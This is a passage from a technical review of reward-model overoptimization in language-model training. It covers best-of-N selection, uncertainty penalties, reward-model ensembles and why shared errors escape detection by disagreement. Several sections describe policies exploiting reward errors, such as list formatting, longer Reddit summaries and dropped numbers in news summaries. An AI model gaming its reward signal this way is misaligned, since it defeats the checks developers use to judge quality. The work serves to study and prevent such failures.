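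The researchers prove a guarantee for an idealized setting of this kind. They assume that the reward model is exactly right about the directions its training covered and arbitrarily wrong about the others, and that the true reward depends only on the covered directions. Under these assumptions, the regret of ordinary best-of-N grows like √(log N). With a strong enough penalty on the distance from the covered directions, the regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. But how strong the penalty must be depends on how wrong the reward model is in the uncovered directions, which can't be known without evidence about the true reward.

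The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The main test set was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Without retraining the predictor, the researchers also tested the penalty on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

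| Selection rule | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best N | BIG-Bench Hard: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points at N = 512. The paper also reports relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, which match comparisons of the best result with the penalty to the best and final results with reward alone. The text says that accuracy with the penalty rose steadily with N, but the table shows a drop from 82.6% to 81.1%. The penalty still prevented most of the decline seen with reward alone.

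Results depended on what the predictor was trained to imitate. The original curiosity method uses a randomly initialized network as the target, and with that target, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones, but the resulting penalties worked slightly worse. If a predictor also does well on unfamiliar responses, its error can't be used to tell them from familiar ones.

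### Why the penalty can do better without the reward

On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the response with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1% correct answers at N = 512, twice as many as the combined rule. A pure uncertainty estimate shouldn't do this, because if the reward scores carried no information, every response would have the same posterior mean, and choosing the least uncertain one would do no better than choosing at random.

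The penalty did better than a random draw. With N = 1 there is only one response to choose, so all three rules have the same accuracy. Apart from sampling noise, that accuracy can't exceed the reward-only rule's best result, so a single draw was right at most about 17.3% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. Unusual responses were worse on average, which means the prediction error must contain information about quality itself. In Bayesian terms, the penalty lowered the prior mean for unusual responses as well as correcting for noise in their scores.

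Adding the reward can then hurt. Suppose the expected true reward, given the estimated reward r̂ and the prediction error α, is roughly a·r̂ − b·α plus a constant. The best rule weights r̂ and the penalty on α in the ratio of a to b. If a is zero or negative among the candidates, any positive weight on r̂ makes the choice worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the reward alone fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as the search grew, which suggests that a was negative among the highest-scoring responses.

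Much of the information in the prediction error seems to be about the answer's format. The researchers prompted the language model to put its final number after a row of hash marks. In one example, a long, wrong answer without the marks fell from first out of 1,000 under the reward model to 996th under the combined rule. In another, a short, correct answer with the marks rose from 976th to first. The researchers say that most responses to easier problems contain the right answer, and that the penalty filters out those in the wrong format.

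The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a problem with format, because many of its tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score much higher. The reward model probably favoured responses without an answer the grading program could read. Some of these may have reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing.

If so, a simple rule that discards responses without a properly marked answer might produce much of the same gain. The researchers compare their method with other ways of restraining best-of-N, but not with this filter, so it's unclear how much the penalty detects beyond bad formatting. Detecting bad formatting is useful, but it doesn't show that a penalty would catch a well-formatted answer that the reward model overrates.

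The predictor's training data limit what it can detect. It is trained on responses from the language model instead of the reward model's own training examples. Its prediction error is therefore low for the kinds of responses the language model often writes, even if nobody has ever compared such responses. If the language model often flatters the user and the reward model overrates flattery, the error will be small and the penalty won't help.

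### Comparing the uncertainty estimates themselves

Experiments that measure only the final result can't tell whether a penalty worked because its uncertainties were accurate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, instead compares the uncertainty estimates directly. It covers four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that all use the features of one language model,
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters,
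- dropout, which computes the score 20 times with different features randomly switched off,
- a Bayesian linear layer, which uses the ridge formula with a Laplace approximation.

The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known preferences. They gave each reward score an interval and called a prediction confident if the intervals for the two responses didn't overlap. Their main metric rewards confident predictions that rank the pair correctly and penalizes confident predictions that rank it wrongly.

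The Bayesian linear layer had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the training sets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods did much better when they were built on a trained reward model than on a general language model. Most earlier studies had started from general models, so some of their weak results may come from poor features rather than the uncertainty method.

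Larger reward models brought diminishing returns. They ranked more pairs correctly, but their confident mistakes didn't decrease as fast as their confident correct predictions increased. A penalty based on disagreement or posterior variance barely affects confident mistakes, so a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily make the penalty more effective.

All four methods looked well calibrated by the study's measure for intervals, with typical errors below 0.04 in probability. But this measure counts an error only when the average outcome falls outside the stated bounds. A model that gave bounds of 0 and 1 for every preference would score perfectly without ever making a confident prediction, so the measure of confident correct predictions is also needed.

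*RewardUQ* also describes a problem with ensembles. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in score, so two members can agree on every comparison even if one scores every response 3 points higher. Their scores for each response then have a standard deviation of 2.1 despite this agreement. Such offsets also obscure how much real disagreement varies between responses. If the members' real disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one response and 2 on another, adding an independent offset with a standard deviation of 2 raises these to 2.1 and 2.8. The difference between the responses' lower-confidence-bound penalties is then about half what it should be. The researchers prevent this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps scores centred on zero.

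They chose not to run best-of-N or reinforcement learning so that training details wouldn't obscure the comparison. Their results therefore describe calibration on a fixed set of pairs, not on the responses an optimizer would select.

### Less variation, but no higher average

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, first trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same factual answer about who created Superman. A developer who trains only one reward model gets one of these at random, and the policy inherits its errors.

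Their remedy leaves the score alone and makes the KL penalty depend on the uncertainty. The policy maximizes

average of r̂(y) − β · σ²(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses from π.

Making a response more probable therefore costs more if its score is uncertain. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp[(r̂(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1],

where c is whatever constant makes the sum equal one. This resembles shrinkage. When the noise is large, shrinkage multiplies a score's distance from the prior mean by roughly τ²/σ², and here the distance from c is also divided by σ².

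Banerjee and colleagues omit c from their printed solution, so its probabilities depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale. For example, if two responses have equal scores and are equally likely under the reference model, but have variances of 0.5 and 2, the exact solution at β = 1 gives the less uncertain one a probability of 74%, whatever their score. The printed formula gives it 50% if both scores are 0 and 82% if both are 1. Their experiments optimize the objective directly, so this error doesn't affect the results.

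In each of seven settings, they trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the weighted one. The first setting used the small language model GPT-2, with the average of ten 2-billion-parameter reward models as the training reward and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The other six used Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a commercial or open language model gave each response a range of plausible ratings between 1 and 100. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was the midpoint of the range.

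| Setting | Average true reward, ordinary and weighted | Variance between policies, ordinary and weighted | Chance of ending below the reference model, ordinary and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.076, 0.012 | 29%, 5% |
| Mistral-7B, rated by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09, 33.06 | 0.18, 0.02 | 36%, 7% |
| Mistral-7B, rated by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21, 29.25 | 0.13, 0.04 | 48%, 41% |

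The average true reward didn't differ significantly in any of the seven settings, but the weighted penalty made the outcome more predictable and lowered the risk of ending up worse than the reference model. That helps a developer who trains one policy and must use it.

The weighted penalty may also have reduced the variation by keeping policies closer to the reference model. A uniform range of ratings 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so in the algorithm as printed, the KL penalty on such a response is 33 times as strong as in ordinary training. When the researchers narrowed the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the ratio of the ordinary policies' variance to that of the weighted ones fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to smaller differences in uncertainty between responses, but narrowing the scale also weakens the KL penalty overall. Comparing policies at the same KL distance from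 the reference model would separate the two explanations.

There was also little overoptimization to prevent. If the outcomes are roughly normal, the reported risks imply that ordinary training raised the average true reward by less than a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale in all six settings with rated responses. The researchers defined the true reward in those settings as the midpoint of the range, so the noise had no bias and a known variance. The results therefore can't show how the method would handle a reward model that is consistently wrong about some kind of response.

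### What the designs leave open

| Experiment | Language model | Source of the estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | Reward models, 7 million to 1.3 billion | 7-billion reward model |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Reward model, 70 million | 7-billion reward model |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | 3 billion | OpenAssistant reward model | Correct answers |
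| Banerjee and colleagues, ensemble | GPT-2 | Ten reward models, 2 billion each | 8-billion reward model |
| Banerjee and colleagues, ratings | 0.5 and 7 billion | Ratings by a language model | Midpoint of the ratings |

These are small models by current standards. Gao and colleagues found that true reward falls more slowly with larger reward models, so a penalty has less to prevent. But *RewardUQ* found that larger models still make confident mistakes. We can't tell from the small experiments which effect matters more at the scale of current systems.

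Using a second reward model in place of the true reward is convenient, but it removes one source of error. Coste and Yang's smaller models learned from labels that the larger model produced. Any preference they share with the larger model, such as one for confident or lengthy answers, counts as true quality in these experiments. If human raters overvalue such answers, a penalty could look successful without correcting the mistake. Measuring success by correct answers to mathematics problems avoids this, but most uses of reward models concern qualities that no program can check.

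The strength of the penalty is a further problem. Coste and Yang compared several strengths by their effect on the stand-in for the true reward. The GSM8K study varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only), after putting both on the same scale:

| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy at best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
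| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1.0 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Choosing the best of six weights by measured accuracy is also subject to the optimizer's curse, but the effect is small. If the noise in each result has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, choosing among six equally good weights would overstate accuracy by about 0.4 points. The larger difficulty is finding a good weight without access to the true reward. The researchers describe the method as fairly robust to the choice of weight, but at N = 512 a weight of 0.2 recovers only 1.3 points, compared with 9.8 for a weight of 0.8.

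A developer who can measure true reward well enough to tune a penalty can also use those measurements to choose N, so the fair comparison is between each rule's results at its best N. On that comparison, adding the penalty to the reward gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on MATH-500 and 1.2 on BIG-Bench Hard. The much larger gains at N = 512 matter to a developer who can't tell when to stop searching, but that developer can't tune the penalty either. A weight that works on one task may be wrong for another. Combining the reward with the penalty gave the best results on GSM8K, while the penalty alone did better on the other two test sets.

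## Why does the optimizer select where the reported uncertainty is too small?

The case for penalties so far depends on the reward model reporting the correct uncertainty σ. In practice it reports an estimate σ̂, which has its own errors. A rule that maximizes r̂ − kσ̂ therefore favours responses whose reported uncertainties are too low, as well as those whose scores are too high.

Write e for the error in the score and u for the error in the uncertainty, so that r̂ = r + e and σ̂ = σ + u. Then

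r̂ − kσ̂ = (r − kσ) + (e − ku).

Underestimating a response's uncertainty by 1 raises its penalized score by k, just as overestimating its reward by k does. If both errors average zero for every response, the penalized score is an unbiased estimate of r − kσ. Smith and Winkler's theorem then applies, so the selected response's penalized score is, on average, higher than its r − kσ. The margin kσ may still keep the penalized score below the true reward, but errors in σ̂ reduce that margin. If the errors are normal and independent, the share of the overstatement that comes from the uncertainty rises with k and equals the variance of ku divided by the variance of e − ku, where e is the error in the score and u is the error in σ̂.

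Investment analysts met this problem decades ago. Harry Markowitz's 1952 method for choosing a portfolio weighs expected return against variance, both of which the investor has to estimate. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, wrote that the method tends to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates and can do worse than putting equal amounts into every asset, though he still preferred it to many ad hoc techniques. *Deconstructing Black Litterman*, a paper from New Frontier Advisors, says the method puts too much money into assets with overestimated returns or underestimated variances.

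Shepard (2009), in *Second Order Risk*, gives an example in which only the risk estimates are wrong. Two assets have the same expected return and a true standard deviation of 10%. A manager estimates both standard deviations from past returns and buys the asset that looks safer. The manager's risk forecasts average 8.7%, while those of an investor who always holds the first asset have no such bias. The effect grows with the number of assets. For 500 assets and four years of daily returns, Shepard's correction doubles the forecast standard deviation. In his tests on about 1,800 large US stocks, risk forecasts were much too low for optimized portfolios but nearly right for random portfolios of the same stocks, so the optimization caused the error.

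*High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (El Karoui, 2010) explains where the bias comes from. Suppose that p uncorrelated assets all have variance 1, and an analyst estimates their variances and correlations from n observations. Every portfolio whose squared weights sum to 1 has a true variance of 1, but the lowest estimated variance among these portfolios is only about (1 − √(p/n))². With 100 assets and 250 observations, roughly a year of trading days, that is 0.14.

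### Chance agreement in a small ensemble

The same thing can happen with the disagreement between reward models. Suppose the K members of an ensemble have independent normal errors with the same variance. The sample variance of their scores, multiplied by K − 1 and divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean K − 1 and variance 2(K − 1). The relative standard error of the sample variance is therefore √(2/(K − 1)). This is 71% for five members, the figure Hahami and colleagues give, and 32% for 20.

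With five members, the chance that the reported standard deviation is less than a fraction c of the true one is

1 − (1 + 2c²) · exp(−2c²).

The reported uncertainty has a 9% chance of being less than half the true value, a 0.7% chance of being less than a quarter of it, and a 0.02% chance of being less than a tenth. Underestimates this large are rare for any one response, but a large search is likely to include some. Among 100 equally noisy responses, the smallest reported uncertainty is typically about a quarter of the true value. Among 10,000, it is typically about 8% of the true value.

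The damage to the choice is limited, because the average of independent normal errors is statistically independent of their sample variance. Close agreement by chance therefore doesn't make the average score more likely to be too high. It only adds noise to the ranking. To see how much, let σ be the error in the ensemble's average score, with τ = σ = 1, N = 100 and k = 2:

| | Correct σ | σ̂ from five members |
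|---|---|---|
| Reported uncertainty of the winner | 1.0 | about 0.6 |
| Penalized score of the winner | 1.5 | about 2.0 |
| True reward of the winner | 1.8 | about 1.6 |

The true reward falls by less than a tenth, but the forecast is affected more. The penalized score was safely below the true reward and is now about 0.4 above it.

Chance agreement among ensemble members does more harm when some responses really are noisier than others. If a response has noise 3, there is about a 1 in 670 chance that the noise estimated from five members will be 0.5 or less, and the response then gets the same small penalty as a precise one.

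In some ensembles, the members share the same features and differ only in the weights that turn them into a score. With five members, the deviations from the average weights add up to zero, so they cover at most four independent directions. If there are 1,000 features, a response can change in at least 996 other directions without changing the members' disagreement, even if the weights in those directions are just as uncertain. The reported variance is still right on average for any response fixed in advance, but an optimizer that can vary responses freely may raise the score along directions that don't affect the disagreement, and so avoid any added penalty.

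### A rare kind of response with understated noise

More ensemble members reduce these chance errors, but they don't help if the reported uncertainty is wrong for a whole class of responses. In an example with invented numbers, true rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model reports noise of 0.5 for every response. That is correct for 999 responses in 1,000, but the remaining one, which we call risky, has noise of 3.

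On average, the calibration looks almost perfect. The root-mean-square error is 0.509, close to the reported uncertainty of 0.5, and a lower bound that should hold 95% of the time holds 94.97% of the time. A test on 1,000 random responses has a 37% chance of including no risky ones. The penalty is 0.5k for every response, so no choice of k changes which response the optimizer selects.

Scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, for ordinary responses and √10, or 3.16, for risky ones. The highest of N draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on gwern.net, compares ways to compute these averages.

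In a sample of 10,000, about ten responses are risky. Their highest score averages 3.16 × 1.54, or 4.9, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary responses. Correct shrinkage would multiply the top risky score by 0.1 and the top ordinary score by 0.8, so the expected true rewards are 0.5 for the risky response and 3.4 for the ordinary one. In a sample of 100,000, about 100 responses are risky. The highest score averages 7.9 for the risky responses and 4.9 for the ordinary ones, and the expected true rewards are 0.8 and 3.9.

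The number of risky responses varies from sample to sample. Integrating over that variation gives:

| N | Chance that a risky response wins | Average true reward of the winner | Average if nothing were risky | How often the winner's 95% bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 85% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 19% |
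| 100,000 | 99.6% | 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.1% |

The last column shows selection-conditional calibration. Part of its decline is the ordinary optimizer's curse, since at N = 10,000 the bound would hold only 47% of the time even without risky responses. The rest comes from the understated noise. The 94.97% figure doesn't show this decline because it averages over all responses.

The problem could be easy to miss in a small experiment. At N = 512, the largest search in *From Curiosity to Caution*, the optimizer would select a risky response only about 7% of the time, and the average true reward would still be close to its peak.

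In the earlier example with blunders, which also mixed two noise levels, the analyst knew how common blunders were and could distrust very high scores. The reported uncertainty here leaves that information out, so the optimizer cannot correct for the fact that most scores above about 4.2 belong to risky responses.

In KL-penalized training, the change can be more abrupt. The exact solution multiplies each group's probability by exp(v/(2β²)), where v is the variance of its scores. This gives risky responses 7% of the policy's probability at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.5. Their true reward still rises by 1/β, as it does for ordinary responses, but at β = 0.5 the average score overstates the true reward by 18. The policy's KL distance from the reference model is then about 27 instead of 2.5, mostly because the policy selects for errors in the scores.

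Understated uncertainty can have the opposite effect when a program favors uncertain options instead of avoiding them, as is often the case in Bayesian optimization, which uses a model's predictions and uncertainties to choose the next experiment. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) shows a case where the model's intervals were too narrow over the part of the range that contained the best setting, and the program never tried that part. A version that recalibrated its uncertainties widened the intervals after 12 steps and found the best setting. The real outcome observed after every choice provided evidence that the model was overconfident, whereas an optimizer working against a fixed reward model gets only more scores from that same model.

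### Accurate, calibrated and wrong at the optimum

The one-in-1,000 example assumes a hidden flaw. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how ordinary model fitting can create one. They study researchers who fit a model to past outcomes, use it to choose a better policy, and then use a fitted model to estimate the improvement. Of the 55 papers they found in the journal *Management Science* that used a fitted model to choose a policy, 53 also used one to estimate the improvement, and 35 of those used the same model for both steps. Papers that defended the practice most often cited the model's accuracy, and some cited its stability or calibration.

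The paper's first construction has a single treatment with a dose t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data from doses assigned uniformly at random, and fits a straight line through the origin by least squares.

If the peak outcome is 1, the fitted slope is (1 + t₀)/2, so the model recommends the maximum dose and predicts an outcome of (1 + t₀)/2. The true outcome at that dose is 0. The mean squared error over all doses is

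ε(4 − ε)/12, where ε = 1 − t₀.

With t₀ = 0.99, the model explains 96% of the variation in outcomes and its typical error is 0.058. At the dose it recommends, the error is 0.995, about 17 times as large. Moving t₀ closer to 1 makes the model more accurate on average but slightly increases the error at its recommended dose.

Splitting the data, which removes the optimizer's curse when errors are random, doesn't help here. With unlimited data, models fitted to separate halves would be the same line, so the second would have the same error as the first and couldn't reveal it. An ensemble trained on separate samples would also agree perfectly, so a penalty on its disagreement would be zero everywhere. A penalty based on the typical error would be the same at every dose, so it would leave the choice unchanged.

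This model is well calibrated only on average, although Bastani and colleagues call it well calibrated without that qualification, because an accurate model can always express confidence in its predictions. If we sort the doses into ten equal groups at t₀ = 0.99, the top group has a predicted average of 0.945 and a true average of 0.909, which looks like a small error. But in the top 1% of doses, the prediction is about 0.99 and the true average is 0.5. A calibration test would need to examine that 1% separately to find the problem.

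The second construction uses a model flexible enough to represent the truth exactly, but fits it by ridge regression. Each refugee has a characteristic x, which averages zero, and is assigned to location A or B. The true expected outcome is b·x in both places, so the assignment makes no difference. The model also includes an interaction term, equal to x at B and 0 at A. Because almost everyone in the data went to B, x and the interaction term are nearly identical, and ridge regression splits the weight b equally between them.

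The model then correctly predicts b·x at B but predicts b·x/2 at A. For someone with a negative x, A therefore seems better by |b·x|/2. Sending those people to A has a predicted average gain of about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. A new sample assigns people to A and B in the same way, so sample splitting again reproduces the error.

An uncertainty penalty could catch this second mistake. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it, so the posterior standard deviation of each weight is about 0.71τ, where τ is the prior standard deviation. Subtracting one standard deviation cancels A's apparent advantage if τ is more than 0.71b. With a narrower prior, the reported uncertainty is too small and some of the false advantage remains. In the dose example, the error comes from assuming a straight line. No prior on the slope would help, because unlimited data leave no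 uncertainty about the slope.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) draws a related distinction between uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty that only different data would reduce. Recording more refugees at B would hardly help separate the two weights, but sending more people to A would. An analyst can't tell from a single uncertainty number whether more data or different data is needed, and the paper argues that no recalibration can remove the second kind of uncertainty.

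Bastani and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation of refugee placement. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees assigned at random among 43 locations, then used the models to place another 1,000. Employment depended on the person and on the location but not on the combination, and every location was full, so no assignment could change the expected employment rate. The models nevertheless predicted gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22–75% in published work on real placements. The same method would therefore produce large estimated gains even if there were none, though this doesn't show that the published gains are false.

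The size of the bias depended on the model, but the researchers warn against using it to rank model types. Re-evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data removed most of the bias for one kind of random forest but none for a sparse linear model, which made the same mistakes each time. The usual tests of accuracy and calibration measure average performance, while optimization concentrates decisions on cases where large errors remain.

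### Is it enough to rank the uncertainties correctly?

A defender of penalties could reply that the reported uncertainties don't need to be correct. If every one is a third of the true value, tripling k gives the intended penalty. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may already be correcting for this kind of miscalibration, and that calibration becomes essential only when λ is fixed at 1/(2β). More generally, it might be enough for the reported uncertainty to be higher for risky responses than for safe ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes a prediction error that isn't measured in units of reward, and the penalty still improved accuracy on GSM8K.

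The reply is right up to a point. A penalty makes the rule prefer a good response g to a risky one s when

k · [σ̂(s) − σ̂(g)] > r̂(s) − r̂(g).

The required k depends on how far apart the reported uncertainties are, not just on which is larger. Suppose the risky responses in the earlier illustration report noise of 0.6 and the ordinary ones still report 0.5. Then k must be about 6 at N = 10,000 and about 30 at N = 100,000 to offset the average gap between the two groups' highest scores. If the risky responses correctly reported noise of 3, a k of 1.2 would be enough at N = 100,000.

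A multiplier of 30 also magnifies small errors in the uncertainties reported for ordinary responses. If those uncertainties vary at random by 0.05, the penalties vary by 1.5, which is more than the scores do. The average true reward at N = 100,000 then falls from 3.9 to about 2.3, even if no risky response is ever selected.

A cutoff avoids this because it uses only the order of the reported uncertainties. The developer discards, say, the 1% of responses with the highest reported uncertainty and takes the highest score among the rest. In the example, this removes every risky response with almost no loss. But the order has to be right for nearly all the risky responses, and a ranking that is good enough for a small search can fail in a larger one. If the cutoff misses 1% of the risky responses, a sample of 100,000 contains about one of these, and it is selected about 6% of the time. A sample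 of a million contains about ten, and one of them is selected about 35% of the time.

If the order is wrong, a stronger penalty makes the choice worse. This could happen when human raters consistently overvalue a style that is common in the training data, because the reward model would report little uncertainty about it. If the risky responses in the example had a reported noise of 0.4, k = 10 would give them a one-point advantage over the others. At N = 1,000, the optimizer would select one of them about 18% of the time, compared with 12% without a penalty.

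Ranking the uncertainties correctly also isn't enough to forecast what a selected response is worth. Multiplying every reported uncertainty by ten leaves their order unchanged but moves every lower bound, and the guarantee that a selected response is worth at least its penalized score depends on the size of those bounds.

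## Can disagreement among reward models reveal the errors they share?

The calculations for small ensembles assumed that the members make independent mistakes, but real reward models usually don't. Developers tend to start all the members from the same language model and train them on the same comparisons, so every member may overrate the same kinds of response.

Let J be the number of members, and split the error of member j on a response y into two parts:

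e_j(y) = c(y) + u_j(y).

The shared error c(y) is the same for every member. The individual error u_j(y) averages zero and is independent of c and of the other members' individual errors. Averaging the scores reduces the individual errors but leaves c as it was, so the error of the average score has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement depends on how far each member's score lies from the average score. The true reward and the error c are the same for all members, so subtracting the average cancels both. The sample variance of the members' scores therefore equals Var(u) on average, however large c is.

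"Shared" here means shared between members, not between responses. A shared error does harm when it is larger for some responses than for others.

The table compares two kinds of response for an ensemble of five reward models with normally distributed errors. The models' scores differ for one kind and agree for the other.

| | Disputed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Var(u) | 1 | 0.04 |
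| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Error of the average score (standard deviation) | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Overstatement, best of 100 equally good responses | 1.15 | 2.52 |
| The same with 100 members | 0.35 | 2.51 |

The disputed responses have five times the disagreement but less than half the error, so penalizing disagreement makes selection worse. Suppose a sample contains 50 responses of each kind, all equally good. The highest average score is about 1.0 among the disputed responses and 2.3 among those the models agree on. Subtracting one standard deviation of disagreement lowers these scores to 0.0 and 2.1, which increases the lead of the responses with larger errors from 1.3 to 2.1.

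### Why no statistic of the scores can help

A better measure of disagreement wouldn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an unreviewed preprint from August, prove that the scores alone can't identify a shared error. The proof takes one line. Choose any function h(y), add it to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error:

[r(y) + h(y)] + [e_j(y) − h(y)] = r(y) + e_j(y).

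The division of each score into true reward and error has changed, but every member still gives every response the same score as before. Anything a developer can compute from the scores, including their average, minimum, variance and correlations, therefore also stays the same.

Suppose every member scores bulleted answers 2 points higher than plain ones. The members may be right, but if bulleted answers are no better, the members share a 2-point error and best-of-N will favour bullets for no benefit. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs either outside evidence, such as careful human comparisons of the same answer with and without bullets, or an assumption about how the scores are structured. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab test, separates true quality from shared influences by assuming a particular statistical model of the scores, so its accuracy depends on how well that model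 fits.

This limit also affects shrinkage. If the shared error c is independent of the true reward, the covariance between two members' scores across responses is τ² + Var(c), where τ² is the variance of the true reward. Suppose this covariance is 2 and the disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.2. The true reward could have a variance of 2 with no shared error, or the true reward and the shared error could each have a variance of 1. With five members, the response with the highest mean score out of 100 scores 3.55 on average in both cases, but its true reward averages 3.54 in the first case and 1.77 in the second.

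Afrin and Shihab also bound the overstatement of the selected response. The derivation is the same as for a single reward model. If the error of the average score is normal with variance v, or has tails no heavier than that, the expected overstatement for the best of N responses is at most

b + √(2v log N),

where b is the members' average offset for the prompt. The offset can't change the choice, so it drops out of the bound on expected regret, which is 2√(2v log N). Since v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J for normal errors, adding members brings the search term down only to √(2 Var(c) log N), which still grows with N. For the five-member ensemble and N = 100, the bound without an offset is 1.39 for the disputed responses and 3.05 for the agreed ones. A developer can't calculate v from the scores, because it includes Var(c). Afrin and Shihab therefore propose a certificate that uses two outside measures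 of quality.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether differences in pretraining make reward models' errors more independent. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and their sample of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news accurately.

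This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracies on ordinary test data were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores differed much more on responses that an optimizer had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored the winner 2.88 on average. Other models with the same pretraining scored the winner 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored it 2.35.

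The other reward models give second estimates of the winner's value, which corrects the optimizer's curse when errors are independent. Changing only the fine-tuning seed reveals an overstatement of 0.25, and changing the pretraining seed reveals another 0.28. The 2.35 still includes any error that all five pretrainings share.

Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five. A larger reward model judged how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the language model without this selection. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3%, and the ensembles did better:

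| Rule for combining scores | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Averaging produced the improvement, and subtracting the disagreement added nothing. But among the 220-million-parameter models with different pretraining, the subtraction raised the win rate slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%.

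Reinforcement learning exploited errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. In the human comparisons for the helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault on accuracy. Every reward model rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

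Different pretraining still reduced the damage. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty tenfold lowered the score that the larger model gave Reddit summaries by 1.39 when training used a single reward model, and by 0.45 when it used the average of five with different pretraining. This result is less encouraging than that of Coste and colleagues, whose training labels came from a reward model instead of people.

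The evaluator may also have missed some of the damage, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, to judge the responses. Its judgments showed more cases in which further training made the responses worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves responses into regions where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong way. The earlier example with answer length shows how this can happen. The true reward was x − 0.1x², where x is length, and the reward model learned x. Suppose the members learn slightly different slopes, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Their disagreement is 0.02x, but their shared error is 0.1x², which is 5 times the disagreement at x = 1 and 50 times at x = 10. Disagreement increases with length, but the error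 grows faster, so a penalty multiplier tuned on ordinary answers is far too small for long ones.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, directly measured how disagreement relates to error. Their ensemble members all started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons. The researchers first trained a separate reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as correct.

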